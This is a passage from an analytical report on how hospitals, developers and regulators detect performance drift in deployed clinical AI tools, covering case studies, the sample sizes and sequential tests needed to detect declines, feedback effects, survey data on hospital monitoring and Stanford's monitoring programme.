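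The decline in calibration correlated much more strongly with missing and late data than with changes in patient demographics. For the sepsis and deterioration tools, the gaps were mostly in recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished notes. This resembles what happened at Penn. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because data gaps and calibration both got worse over the same months, and two such trends will correlate even if neither causes the other. Kopanitsa's pooled analysis adjusts for time, which helps, but it covers only four systems.

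Missing inputs are visible immediately, but the organisation typically had to wait 3 to 14 days to confirm a case of sepsis and 2 to 8 weeks to confirm an outpatient diagnosis. Its staff could therefore have investigated the missing inputs before they had direct evidence that the predictions were worse.

The study can't show how often staff notice a decline, because Kopanitsa excluded systems that anyone had retrained or given a new threshold during the period, which would rule out any whose decline someone had caught and fixed that way. Kopanitsa also kept the systems anonymous, so another hospital with the same product can't recognise it.

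### Cause, finder and delay

| Case | Drift or poor transfer | Main cause | Who found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis alerts, Michigan | Probably drift; accuracy not measured | Changed meaning of fever, sicker patients | Nurses | 3–4 weeks |
| Epic sepsis model's low AUC, Michigan | Poor transfer | Poor fit to the site | Michigan researchers | About 2 years from data to publication |
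| Cancer mortality model, Penn | Drift | Fewer test results reaching the model | Penn researchers | About 2 years to publication |
| Kidney-injury models, veterans' hospitals | Drift, in research models | Changed cases, some concept drift | Vanderbilt researchers | 5 years from the last data to the thesis |
| VA risk score | Drift | Changed cases | University and VA researchers | Nearly 3 years to the start of the analysis, over 5 to publication |
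| Breast-screening tool, Scotland, standard threshold | Poor transfer | Unfamiliar machines | Researchers, two of them from the developer, using old images | No patients affected |
| Breast-screening tool, Scotland, after the update | Drift | Changed equipment | The same researchers | About 4 years from the last data to publication |
| Google breast-screening AI, London | Drift before launch | Uncertain, possibly equipment | Google and hospital researchers | About 2 weeks after launch |
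| Four tools, Russia | Drift | Probably missing and late data | One researcher, looking back | Up to 2 years without correction |

The delays are not strictly comparable, because researchers know their results well before they publish them, though other hospitals usually have to wait for publication. No case in the table involves the remaining cause, a change to the AI system itself. The best evidence for that cause comes from hosted general-purpose models.

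Four of the declines were visible without data on patient outcomes. Alerts rose at Michigan, flagged visits fell at Penn, and recall rates jumped in both Scotland and London. A developer that received only its tool's outputs could have spotted all four, so developers can detect some declines without seeing diagnoses. The developer would still have needed the hospital to explain what had happened, for example by telling it about the software update in Scotland.

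Counting the veterans flagged as high risk would not have revealed the decline in the VA's score. The score ranks veterans against one another, and VA offices commonly treat the top tenth as high risk, so that count stays about the same however badly the score performs. Detecting the decline required data on outcomes. The VA had those data, along with the inputs and scores, and did not have to negotiate with an outside developer for them. Even so, the published analysis did not begin until January 2023. VA staff may have noticed the decline earlier without publishing anything, and the VA has since produced a newer version of the score. But the case suggests that having all the data achieves little unless someone is responsible for checking them.

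In these cases, detecting the decline was rarely anyone's job. Apart from the Michigan nurses and the London team, the people who noticed it were researchers reviewing old data. A National Cancer Institute grant paid for the work at Penn, but a hospital can't count on a grant for each of its tools.

No regulator found any of these declines, which is unsurprising given how little performance data regulators receive. Developers helped find some of them. Google helped find the problem in London, two employees of the Scottish tool's developer co-wrote the study of that tool, and VA researchers helped find the decline in the VA's own score. Published cases probably understate how often companies notice a decline, since a company can correct its own product without publishing a paper.

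Published cases also come mostly from places where researchers were looking. Parikh is an author of both the Penn study and the VA study, and three of the researchers who counted Epic's alerts also worked on the external validation at Michigan, so four of the nine rows in the table come from two groups. Journals may be more likely to publish a study of a decline than a report that a tool still works, so these cases can't show how common drift is. They probably also make detection look faster than it usually is, because a hospital without an AI committee or a research team could have had the same flood of sepsis alerts in 2020 and published nothing about it.

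## How much data it takes to detect a decline

A hospital that checks its sepsis tool every month may still be unable to tell whether the tool has got worse, because it treats too few patients with sepsis. If the tool catches four of five cases in March and three of five in April, its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% because of one additional missed patient.

### Comparing two periods

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* treats monitoring as a statistical test of whether data from two periods differ. The hospital decides in advance how large a drop in performance it will tolerate. It concludes that the tool has declined only if the new results would be unlikely if performance had dropped by that amount or less. The hospital can instead test against a fixed minimum, such as the sensitivity stated on the label, which helps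 if it has no initial measurement of the tool's performance.

The test can go wrong by raising a false alarm or by missing a real decline. Suppose the tool used to catch 85% of sepsis cases and the hospital wants to know whether it now catches only 75%. The hospital accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall, which statisticians call 80% power. It needs roughly this many confirmed cases of sepsis:

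n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity, 0.85, and p₁ is the new one, 0.75. The values z₁ = 1.645 and z₂ = 0.842 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. The numerator is 0.952. Dividing it by the fall in sensitivity, 0.10, and squaring the result gives 90.6, so the hospital needs 91 cases. Because the formula divides by the square of the fall, detecting a fall half as large takes almost four times as many cases.

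| Fall in sensitivity | Confirmed cases needed | One hospital, 5 cases a month | 40 hospitals, 200 cases a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% to 65% | 25 | 5 months | 4 days |
| 85% to 75% | 91 | 18 months | 2 weeks |
| 85% to 80% | 342 | Nearly 6 years | 7 weeks |
| 85% to 84.75% | About 127,000 | Over 2,000 years | 53 years |

The top row is only a rough guide. The normal approximation is unreliable until the hospital can expect at least five missed cases, which takes 34 cases at 85% sensitivity. All the figures depend on knowing the old sensitivity exactly. If the hospital has to estimate it from its own earlier patients, detecting a fall to 75% takes 197 cases from before the decline and 197 from after it. At five cases a month, each set takes more than three years to collect.

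A rise in false alarms is much quicker to detect, because most patients don't have sepsis. If there are nine patients without sepsis for every one with it, the hospital sees 45 patients without sepsis a month. Detecting an increase in the false-alarm rate from 10% to 20% takes 69 of these patients, or about seven weeks. The hospital would therefore need over a year longer to establish that its tool is missing patients with sepsis than to establish that it is interrupting nurses too often.

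### One hospital or forty

If a bad update lowers sensitivity from 85% to 75% at 40 hospitals, their combined data can reveal the fall in two weeks, after the tool has missed about nine more patients across all 40. If each hospital instead waits for 91 cases of its own, the tool will miss about nine more patients at every hospital, or 364 in all. This is the best statistical argument for making the developer or a shared body such as ECRI's programme responsible for detecting drift.

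If only one of the 40 hospitals has declined, the combined sensitivity falls by a quarter of a percentage point, to 84.75%, and detecting that would take 53 years. Calculating each hospital's figure separately avoids this problem, but the affected hospital still has only five cases a month, so it takes 18 months to collect 91 cases, no matter who counts them. The other 39 hospitals can supply a baseline. They would have about 3,500 cases over the same 18 months, enough to estimate normal sensitivity closely, so the affected hospital might not need 197 earlier cases of its own. But this works only if the tool used to perform about as well at the affected hospital as at the others, and the results for Epic's sepsis model varied widely between sites.

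Comparing 40 hospitals also produces more false alarms. If each has a 5% chance of one, about two will appear to have declined when none has. Keeping the chance of even one false alarm across all 40 to 5% would require about 209 cases from each hospital, or three and a half years of data. For a small hospital, knowing that it has just replaced its laboratory equipment may be more useful than any of these tests.

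### False alarms from repeated testing

If a hospital tests each of its 50 AI models monthly, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, it should expect 50 × 12 × 0.05 = 30 false alarms a year even if none of the models has changed. Any one model has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm that year. Testing several measures or groups of patients for each model would produce more false alarms. Staff have to investigate these alarms, and will probably do so less carefully after a few dozen.

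The hospital could use a stricter test, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. It would then expect fewer than one false alarm a year across all 50 models, but it would need 216 cases instead of 91 to detect the fall from 85% to 75%. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring* also points to methods that limit the share of alarms that are false across many monitors, which is more realistic than trying to prevent every false alarm.

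If a hospital keeps adding new patients to the total and repeating an ordinary test, it will eventually get a false alarm, even if the tool has never changed. Sequential tests are designed for repeated checking. One of the oldest is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, chart, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. To look for a fall from 85% to 75%, a hospital could add four points for every case the tool misses and subtract one for every case it catches, never letting the total go below zero. The points average -0.25 per case while the tool catches 85% of cases, so the total tends to stay low, but they average +0.25 at 75%, so the total tends to climb.

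If the hospital investigates whenever the total reaches 20, it will get a false alarm about once every 420 cases on average, or every seven years at five cases a month. After a real fall to 75%, the total will take about 55 cases, or 11 months, to reach 20. Fifty such charts would give about seven false alarms a year between them, instead of 30. Small hospitals should prefer this method to testing each month's five cases separately, which would discard most of the evidence.

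*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites versions of the chart that adjust for how ill the patients are. It also cites a related sequential test that statisticians applied retrospectively to two British scandals: deaths after children's heart surgery in Bristol, and deaths among the patients of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered many of them.

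*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a newer method that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. The method first calculates a cautious upper limit for the model's original error rate. As outcomes arrive, it recalculates a lower limit for the model's average error rate since release. It raises an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper one by more than the tolerated amount. The method needs no assumption about how the patients change, and it also works if outcomes arrive late and in batches.

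The guarantee makes detection slower, because the average includes all the months when the tool worked well. Suppose the tool misses 15% of cases for three years and then 25%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of five points. The average will take another three years to reach 20%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a faster method, which is to start a new test at every point in time and respond to the first one that raises an alarm. The hospital then has to accept occasional false alarms and can control only how often they occur on average.

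### Outcomes that arrive late or not at all

Late outcomes add a fixed delay. If a model predicts death within 180 days, a check that needs 18 months of patients takes two years. Missing outcomes are worse, since a hospital that confirms the outcomes of only half its cases needs twice as long to collect the same number of confirmed cases.

They can also bias the result, much as in the radiology registry, if the tool influences who gets a definitive test. If doctors biopsy all 80 of the diseased patients a tool flags but only five of the 20 it misses, its sensitivity appears to be 94% when it is really 80%. To correct this, the hospital would have to test some of the patients the tool did not flag, because adding more patients would not remove the bias.

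Tools that write text have no recorded outcome. An AI scribe, for example, drafts the doctor's note from a conversation with the patient, and the only ground truth is the opinion of a clinician who has checked the note. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that one company's system drafts notes for more than a million appointments a week, far more than clinicians can check. Developers therefore use other AI models, known as judges, to grade the notes.

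Judges can miss the kind of error that doctors would find hard to see. In research that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, eight judge designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. In an audit of three commercial scribes, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A developer that rewrites those instructions could therefore create an apparent decline, or hide a real one, without changing the scribe. Regrading a fixed set of old notes would reveal a change in the judge, but clinicians still have to read some new notes to find out whether the judge works on current patients' notes.

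A small number of clinicians' reviews can correct an estimate based on many AI grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines reviews and grades in a sequential test. For example, an AI judge might find faults in 6% of 10,000 notes. Clinicians then read a random 200 and find faults in 12%, while the judge finds faults in 7% of the same 200. The judge's figure is five points too low on those 200 notes, so the corrected estimate for all the notes is 6% + 5%, or 11%. The judge doesn't have to be accurate for this to work, though a poor judge saves little effort. But the clinicians must choose the notes at random and keep reading new ones.

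Some methods can detect a decline without true outcomes. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) estimates which predictions are likely to be wrong and raises an alarm when their number increases significantly. According to Zhang and colleagues, such methods usually need many cases and rest on assumptions that are hard to check. They would be most useful for tools whose outcomes take months to arrive, but a hospital should confirm any alarm against real outcomes before retraining or abandoning the tool.

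### Tools that change the outcomes they predict

When doctors act on a tool's warnings, they can greatly change its measured performance. For example, suppose a tool predicts septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Without treatment, 100 patients would go into shock, and the tool flags 80 of them. Doctors treat all 80 early and prevent shock in 40. The hospital then records 60 cases of shock, 40 flagged and 20 not, and calculates a sensitivity of 67%. The tool still identifies 80% of the patients who need help, but its sensitivity appears to have fallen by 13 points, more than the ten points in the earlier example.

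If doctors stop trusting the tool and ignore its warnings, all 100 patients go into shock. The measured sensitivity returns to 80%, so the hospital's figures improve even though 40 more patients are harmed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in this position as a victim of its own success.

A prediction can also help to make itself true. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that offers a machine for oxygenating the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. The deaths seem to confirm the prediction, and a model retrained on them might predict no chance at all. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that a model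 can do harm while its measured performance stays good, and that if a model ranks patients less accurately after it is deployed, this may be a sign that it is helping.

### What the remedies cost

One possible correction is to count only patients whom doctors did not treat, since the tool's warnings had no effect on their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can cause false alarms, because untreated patients mostly have low scores and the mix of scores changes as doctors come to trust the tool more or less. The researchers, from the University of California, San Francisco and the FDA, instead compare untreated patients who have similar scores.

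Doctors may still treat the patients who look sickest, so of the untreated patients with a predicted risk of 30%, perhaps only 20% have the outcome. A constant gap doesn't stop the hospital from detecting drift, because a later rise from 20% to 30% would still show that something had changed. But if the doctors' habits change at the same time, the hospital can't separate the effect of drift from the effect of the new habits. And if doctors trust the tool enough to treat everyone with a high score, there are no untreated high-risk patients left to compare.

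A hospital could avoid these assumptions by withholding the tool's warnings for a random group of patients, known as a hold-out set. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of feedback effects, lists this as one proposed solution but describes it as difficult in practice, for example with models that predict death. If a hospital with five cases a month withholds warnings for a tenth of its patients, it would take 15 years to collect 91 cases from that group. Forty such hospitals could do it in less than five months. But if the warnings would have reached 80% of those 91 patients and prevented shock in half of them, about 36 people would suffer avoidable shock. An ethics committee is unlikely to approve that for a tool that doctors already believe works.

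*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a more limited experiment, in which the user periodically sets aside a batch of cases to test whether predictions are changing outcomes. A hospital could use this to learn when its ordinary figures need correcting, but it would still have to measure the tool's performance separately.

Randomising patients doesn't always speed up detection. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Doctors could respond to a prediction by scheduling a follow-up appointment. Randomly assigning appointments sped up detection when outcomes changed for patients with an appointment, who were less common in ordinary practice, but slowed it when outcomes changed for patients without one.

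The best-performing method checked whether the predicted risks had become too extreme in any group of patients, and it worked about as well with ordinary records as with randomised data. It is probably the most practical of these options for a hospital. But analysts must assume that the records capture the reasons for doctors' decisions, and an alarm may mean only that the model was badly calibrated from the start.

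Balcarcel and colleagues also discuss trials that randomly assign whole wards or hospitals to work with or without a model. These trials measure whether patients benefit, which matters more than accuracy, but they can take years, and the patients or the model may have changed by the end. Recording how often clinicians follow a tool's advice is much cheaper. If apparent accuracy falls while clinicians are acting on most warnings, the hospital should consider whether treatment explains the fall before switching the tool off.

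Because of these corrections, a developer judging a tool that doctors act on would need more from its customers than a monthly file of scores and diagnoses. It would also need to know which patients received treatment, when and, as far as possible, why.

### When the inputs change but accuracy does not

Outcomes are slow and easily distorted, but watching the inputs instead can cause false alarms, because a tool may work just as well or even better after its patients change. If it catches 90% of sepsis cases after surgery and 70% of the others, its overall sensitivity will rise when the hospital begins to admit more surgical patients. Podkopaev and Ramdas use "benign" for changes that do no significant damage, and argue that a monitor should ignore them.

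*Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario, Canada. The pandemic provided a real test because Covid produced previously uncommon patterns on the images. A monitor that combined the images with the model's outputs detected the change after a delay, while the model's AUC, averaged over 14 findings, hardly changed. That average could have hidden a decline in performance on a single finding. In the researchers' other experiments, results for individual findings shifted more than the averages did.

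*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) altered a chest X-ray model's internal representation of the images in six ways that left its outputs the same, apart from negligible rounding errors. A monitor of the internal representation raised an alarm all six times, and a monitor of the outputs never did. A further experiment, with two other models, made six changes that did shift the outputs. The representation monitor missed all six, while the output monitor caught the four larger ones. These changes were artificial, but they show that an input-side monitor can correctly detect a change in the data without indicating whether accuracy has changed, and that the absence of an alarm doesn't prove the model is safe.

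Hospitals can still use input monitoring to decide when to pay for a proper check and to notice when a review sample has gone out of date. Suppose a tool gives false alarms for 10% of men and 20% of women. A hospital whose patients are 90% men will find a false-alarm rate of 11% in a review sample with the same proportions. If its patients become 90% women and it keeps using the old sample, it will still find 11% when the true rate is 19%.

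Small hospitals also have a shortage of data for monitoring. Kore and colleagues tested whether their monitor could detect an increase in the share of male patients. It detected a 40% increase with 4,000 images in each comparison group, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A large radiology department might take 4,000 chest X-rays in a few days, while a small one could need months.

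## What hospitals monitor and what they can afford

The American Hospital Association told the FDA that some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff to look for flaws in the AI they buy. Yet in the association's survey for 2024, 79% of the hospitals that used predictive AI reported evaluating or monitoring at least a few of their models after launch. Both statements can be true, because a hospital could give that answer after a single check.

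### The national survey

The American Hospital Association surveys US hospitals about their information technology, with funding from ASTP, the federal office for health technology policy. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses the answers. In 2024, 2,253 hospitals replied, a response rate of 51%. The figures leave out veterans' and other federal hospitals.

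Chang and colleagues estimate that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in their records systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. They weighted the replies by hospital size, region and other characteristics to account for hospitals that didn't answer. But hospitals interested in AI may have been more likely to reply, which weighting can't correct for, so the true figures may be lower.

The survey asked users what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It asked this separately for accuracy, bias and, for the first time in 2024, "post-implementation evaluation or monitoring". Among hospitals with predictive AI, 58% had monitored all or most of their models after launch, about 20% had monitored some or a few, and about 3% had monitored none. Another 18% answered "don't know".

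The 18 may be the most informative group. The questionnaire went to whoever knew most about the hospital's technology, typically the chief information officer. If that person can't say whether anyone monitors the models, the hospital probably doesn't monitor them in any organised way.

Published figures from this survey differ widely, depending on whether they include hospitals that check only a few of their models. A Health Affairs study of the 2023 answers from more than 2,400 hospitals reported that 61% of users had checked accuracy on their own data and 44% had checked for bias. For the same year, Chang and colleagues give figures of 80% and 73% for hospitals that had checked at least a few models, and 63% and 44% for those that had checked all or most. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, states that in 2024 only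 58.1% of US hospitals monitored their AI after launch. That figure, too, almost certainly counts only hospitals that monitored all or most of their models.

Hospitals seem to be checking more of their models. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals that had checked all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that had checked them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. But a hospital that checks accuracy only once, before launch, can miss a later decline.

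### What a "yes" can mean

A hospital could answer yes to the survey's question about "evaluation or monitoring" if it had a daily dashboard or had done a single review a month after launch. *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, which draws on interviews with 21 experts, reports that most institutions monitored their models ad hoc. Two of the experts described limited checks that could also have counted as a yes. A chief medical informatics officer at a large academic hospital recalled that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the first improvement was to check each model at least once a year. A physician at another academic centre described putting a tool into use and later comparing its overall results with the published ones.

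The words "hospital or health system" also mean that if a chain of 40 hospitals calculates one sensitivity figure for all of them, each can truthfully report that it monitors its sepsis tool, although the combined figure would hide a decline at any one site. Some hospitals do seem to answer for their parent organisation. Of the critical access hospitals that use predictive AI, 44% reported using models they had developed themselves. These are remote hospitals with about 25 beds at most, so in many cases the parent organisation presumably built the models.

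The survey also asked who was accountable for evaluating models, and hospitals could choose more than one answer. Two-thirds named a committee or task force for predictive AI, 60% named department leaders, 55% a senior executive and 41% IT staff. Only 3% named nobody, while 58% named three or more parties. Chang and colleagues liken this to banking, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model, but in a bank the three have different jobs. A hospital with four accountable parties might have divided the work among them, or each might assume that another is doing it.

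A "yes" therefore shows only that someone at the hospital or its parent has looked at a model since launch, not which measure they used, how many cases they had or what they would have done about a bad result. People who work in the field tend to describe less monitoring than the survey does. AMIA's *Scaling AI Monitoring in Clinical Care*, a conference panel of informatics specialists, started from the view that few health systems have robust processes for continuous monitoring. Stanford HAI, the university's AI policy institute, takes a similar view of radiology tools. *From Algorithm to Bedside* goes further, stating that most deployed clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, which fits the survey only if a one-off check doesn't count as systematic. These are judgements, not counts, but the interviews suggest they are closer to the truth about drift than the 79% figure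 is.

### How Stanford monitors its tools

Stanford Health Care has one of the best-documented programmes. In 2023 it set common rules for assessing, approving and monitoring AI. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan et al., 2025) describes the monitoring rules, which require a written plan for each tool. The plan states which measures to follow, when to review them, who must act if they change and what that person should do. Settling the last two in advance avoids a dispute over responsibility after the measures have worsened.

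The measures fall into three groups. The details in the table come mainly from *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026), which describes ChatEHR, a Stanford system that applies large language models (LLMs), the kind behind chatbots, to patients' records. The owners listed in the table come from a weaker source, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, which is a consultancy's summary of the monitoring framework.

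| | What Stanford measures | Who owns the measure | What prompts action |
|---|---|---|---|
| System integrity: does the tool run and get its data? | Errors, timeouts, response times, records processed | Data and software engineers | Failures, or data that no longer match an earlier extract |
| Performance: is the output right? | Agreement with clinicians' labels, clinicians' feedback, unsupported statements in summaries | Data scientists and clinical informatics staff | Rising disagreement, or a new or withdrawn LLM |
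| Impact: does anyone benefit? | Share of flagged patients who get follow-up, time saved, usage, running cost | Business analysts and the department using the tool | A measure below its required level |

According to OwnYourAI, 12 tools have such plans, and staff review the measures monthly, quarterly or yearly. It also gives 75% to 125% as the acceptable performance range. If those are percentages of the level at launch, a tool's sensitivity could fall from 80% to 60% before anyone had to act, which would be very loose for a sepsis alert.

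Stanford uses ChatEHR for some fixed tasks, which it calls automations, such as screening patients for transfer to another hospital. For each one, clinicians label a set of real cases with the right answers. Outside companies change their models on their own schedule (Keyes, 2025, *Trust but verify*), so staff rerun these cases whenever a supplier updates or withdraws the LLM. Staff also add clinicians' later judgments to the set so that it better reflects current patients.

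They also re-extract some of the same patients' records from time to time and compare them with the saved versions. This is a cheap way to find faults upstream in the data feed, which rerunning saved records can miss.

Between reruns, Stanford relies on the clinicians who use the output. One automation reads a patient's notes and recommends whether the patient should see a specialist, citing evidence from the chart. A clinician then agrees or disagrees, and the records system stores the decision. If disagreement rises, the data science team looks for a cause, such as a change in how doctors write their notes.

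This gives Stanford an opinion on each case within days, without waiting for outcomes. As in the radiology registry, though, clinicians may check less carefully as they get used to the tool. Suppose 10 of every 100 recommendations are wrong and clinicians spot eight of them. Later 16 are wrong, but clinicians still spot only eight. Disagreement stays at 8% even though errors have risen by 60%. Stanford would see the rise only if some clinicians judged a sample of cases without seeing the recommendation.

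The other way to use ChatEHR is a chat window, which Stanford opened to about 7,000 doctors and other senior clinicians in September 2025. They can ask anything, so no test set can cover every use. Shah and colleagues found benchmarks insufficient for monitoring the chat window, so they sort the questions by type and check the most common output, summaries of a patient's record, for unsupported statements. Software breaks each summary into claims and compares them with the patient's notes. In a 10% sample of sessions from the first three months, it found an average of 0.73 claims per summary with no basis in the notes and 1.60 that contradicted them. Repeating the check would show whether these rates are rising, if the checking software stays the same.

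The monitoring has led to at least three decisions. A monthly report showed that an older LLM, GPT-4o mini, made far more unsupported claims than two others in use, and Keyes's team recommended dropping it. According to OwnYourAI, a review of a tool that screens inpatients for hospice care led Stanford to expand its use. Stanford also changed its follow-up procedure for patients flagged by a model for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, because too few were getting the recommended tests. More of them got tested after the change. A developer that monitored only the model's accuracy would have missed the lack of follow-up testing.

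None of the three followed a slow decline in a tool's accuracy, so they don't show how quickly Stanford would notice one. Stanford also has unusual control because it built ChatEHR itself and can move a task from one company's LLM to another's. A hospital that finds a fault in a purchased sepsis tool has to ask the developer to fix it.

### What the programme requires

Stanford's data science team sits within its IT department and includes software engineers, product managers and data scientists, with help from the university's faculty and students. The hospital had to recruit some of the team for this work, its chief medical information officer said in Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026). Its top executives attend the AI committees instead of sending deputies. Shah and colleagues' paper has 57 authors, although most of them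 presumably spend little of their time on monitoring.

Shah and colleagues estimate that ChatEHR saved about $6 million in its first year, counting lower costs, staff time and extra revenue, but this estimate doesn't measure the cost of monitoring. Clinicians' time is probably a large part of that cost. Discussing the hourly rate for a clinician to label cases, Keyes told his audience that "whatever number you're thinking of, it's too low". Stanford keeps this cost down by collecting verdicts from clinicians who are using the tool anyway.

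Few hospitals seem to have arranged for that kind of feedback. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI. Nearly all the studies had involved doctors in development and testing, but none described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The review doesn't establish Yesil's conclusion that oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live", because Yesil gives neither the review's title nor how it chose the studies, and researchers often write up a tool soon after launch, before there is much oversight to describe. Stanford's stored verdicts are also a counterexample, since they are a formal mechanism for this oversight.

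### Small and independent hospitals

The 2024 survey gives separate figures for different kinds of hospital. The last three columns cover only hospitals that use predictive AI.

| | Use predictive AI | Monitor all or most models after launch | Use their records vendor's models | Use self-developed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 38% | 82% | 23% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 62% | 79% | 55% |
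| Critical access | 50% | 47% | 90% | 44% |
| Other than critical access | 80% | 61% | 77% | 52% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 53% | 85% | 46% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 65% | 79% | 53% |

The gap in monitoring between system members and independent hospitals is 24 points, twice the 12-point gap between the largest and smallest hospitals. The main reason is probably that a small hospital in a system can rely on a central team, though some of the gap may come from members giving their parent system's answer instead of their own.

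Wealthier hospitals have this problem too. Among independent hospitals, 37% use predictive AI and 62% of those don't report monitoring most of it, which amounts to about 23% of all independent hospitals. The equivalent share for hospitals in systems is higher, at 33%, because they use so much more AI. Even among hospitals with 400 beds or more, about a third of those that use predictive AI don't report monitoring most of their models.

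There are few reliable figures on the cost of monitoring. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, an October 2026 paper on Chinese hospitals with few resources, treats monitoring as a permanent service that needs staff, and warns that counting it as general IT overhead can hide whether existing staff have time for it. One of its examples, UW Health in Wisconsin, uses dashboards and a weekly review. Another is a six-month report from a New York health system, whose abstract lists needs for training, analytics and technical support but doesn't give their cost. IHI, a US institute that works on improving healthcare, judges that most health systems don't yet have the staff or money to monitor comprehensively. It describes hospitals that make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model.

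An example with invented figures shows why this is hard for a small hospital. Suppose each tool takes a data scientist two days a quarter. A hospital with ten tools needs 80 days a year, about a third of a full-time job. A hospital with three tools needs only 24 days, but in a remote town it would struggle to fill a job for a tenth of the week, and it would lose all its expertise if that person left. It could instead hire a consultant or share a data scientist with other hospitals, as hospitals in the same health system already do.

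Labelling cases also takes clinicians' time. If a clinician needs ten minutes for each of 100 cases, one round of labelling for one tool takes about 17 hours. Several clinicians can share that work at a large hospital, but a hospital with two doctors on duty would lose one of them for two days.

Some useful monitoring costs so little that any hospital able to run an AI tool can afford it. Four of the declines in clinical AI described earlier, at Michigan and Penn and in Scotland and London, showed up in simple counts of alerts, flagged visits or recalls. A nurse or IT technician could record the sepsis tool's weekly alerts and missing laboratory values in a spreadsheet, note the date of every software change, and call the developer when a number jumps.

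Counting alerts wouldn't reveal a fall in sensitivity that left their number unchanged, and more money would be of limited help in detecting one. A hospital with five sepsis cases a month needs about 18 months to detect a ten-point fall, even with Stanford's whole team to analyse the figures. A small hospital would do better to use its limited staff time to confirm diagnoses and send them to the developer or a shared body, which can combine them with other hospitals' cases.

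Many small hospitals would have to rely on the vendor for the analysis. Nine in ten critical access hospitals with predictive AI use models from the company that supplies their records software, so that company already handles most of the necessary data. Among hospitals that use the market leader's records software, 63% monitored most of their models, compared with 49% of hospitals with other vendors. That vendor's monitoring tools may explain some of the gap, but so may other differences between the hospitals, such as size.

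Stanford HAI has suggested requiring vendors to supply performance monitoring with radiology tools. It also describes a method that estimates how confident a doctor should be in each result from an AI tool that looks for brain bleeds. The estimate is available immediately, without a confirmed diagnosis, which would suit a hospital with no analysts. Someone would still have to compare the estimates with real diagnoses to check that they remain reliable.

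### Evidence on whether ordinary hospitals can detect drift

A better survey would ask about individual tools. For its sepsis model, a hospital could report when it last compared alerts with diagnoses, how many confirmed cases it used, what sensitivity it found and what result would have made it act. Anyone could then work out the smallest decline the hospital was likely to notice. For example, a hospital that used 25 cases might have caught a fall in sensitivity from 85% to 65%, but probably not a fall to 75%.

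*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 overview of earlier reviews, argues that researchers should stop making the general case for monitoring and find out how to do it, including which measures should trigger action and how a hospital should check calibration when outcomes are late or few.

The most direct test of a hospital's monitoring would be a drill in which researchers give the hospital a stream of old patient records with a tool's scores, having secretly made the scores less accurate from a certain date. Staff would monitor the stream as usual, and the researchers would record how long they took to raise an alarm, how many false alarms they raised first and how many hours they spent. Since the records are old, no patient would be at risk. The record of staff hours would also provide the missing evidence on what monitoring costs.

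The hospitals would have to be a random sample that included independent and critical access hospitals, because hospitals that volunteered would mostly resemble Stanford. If hospitals in large systems caught the decline and independent ones didn't, there would be a good case for making deployers mainly responsible for detection only where they have a central team. If even the large systems missed it, the developer or a shared body would have to do most of the detection everywhere, and hospitals would mainly need to supply outcome data.

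## Whether predetermined change control plans make developers look for drift

A developer that discovers its sepsis tool is missing more cases than it used to may not be able to repair it quickly. The FDA generally requires a new application before a developer makes a change that could significantly affect an authorised device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining a model easily could. Until the FDA decides, hospitals have to keep using the weaker version or do without the tool. This gives the developer a reason not to look for drift, since it might find a fault that it can't yet fix.

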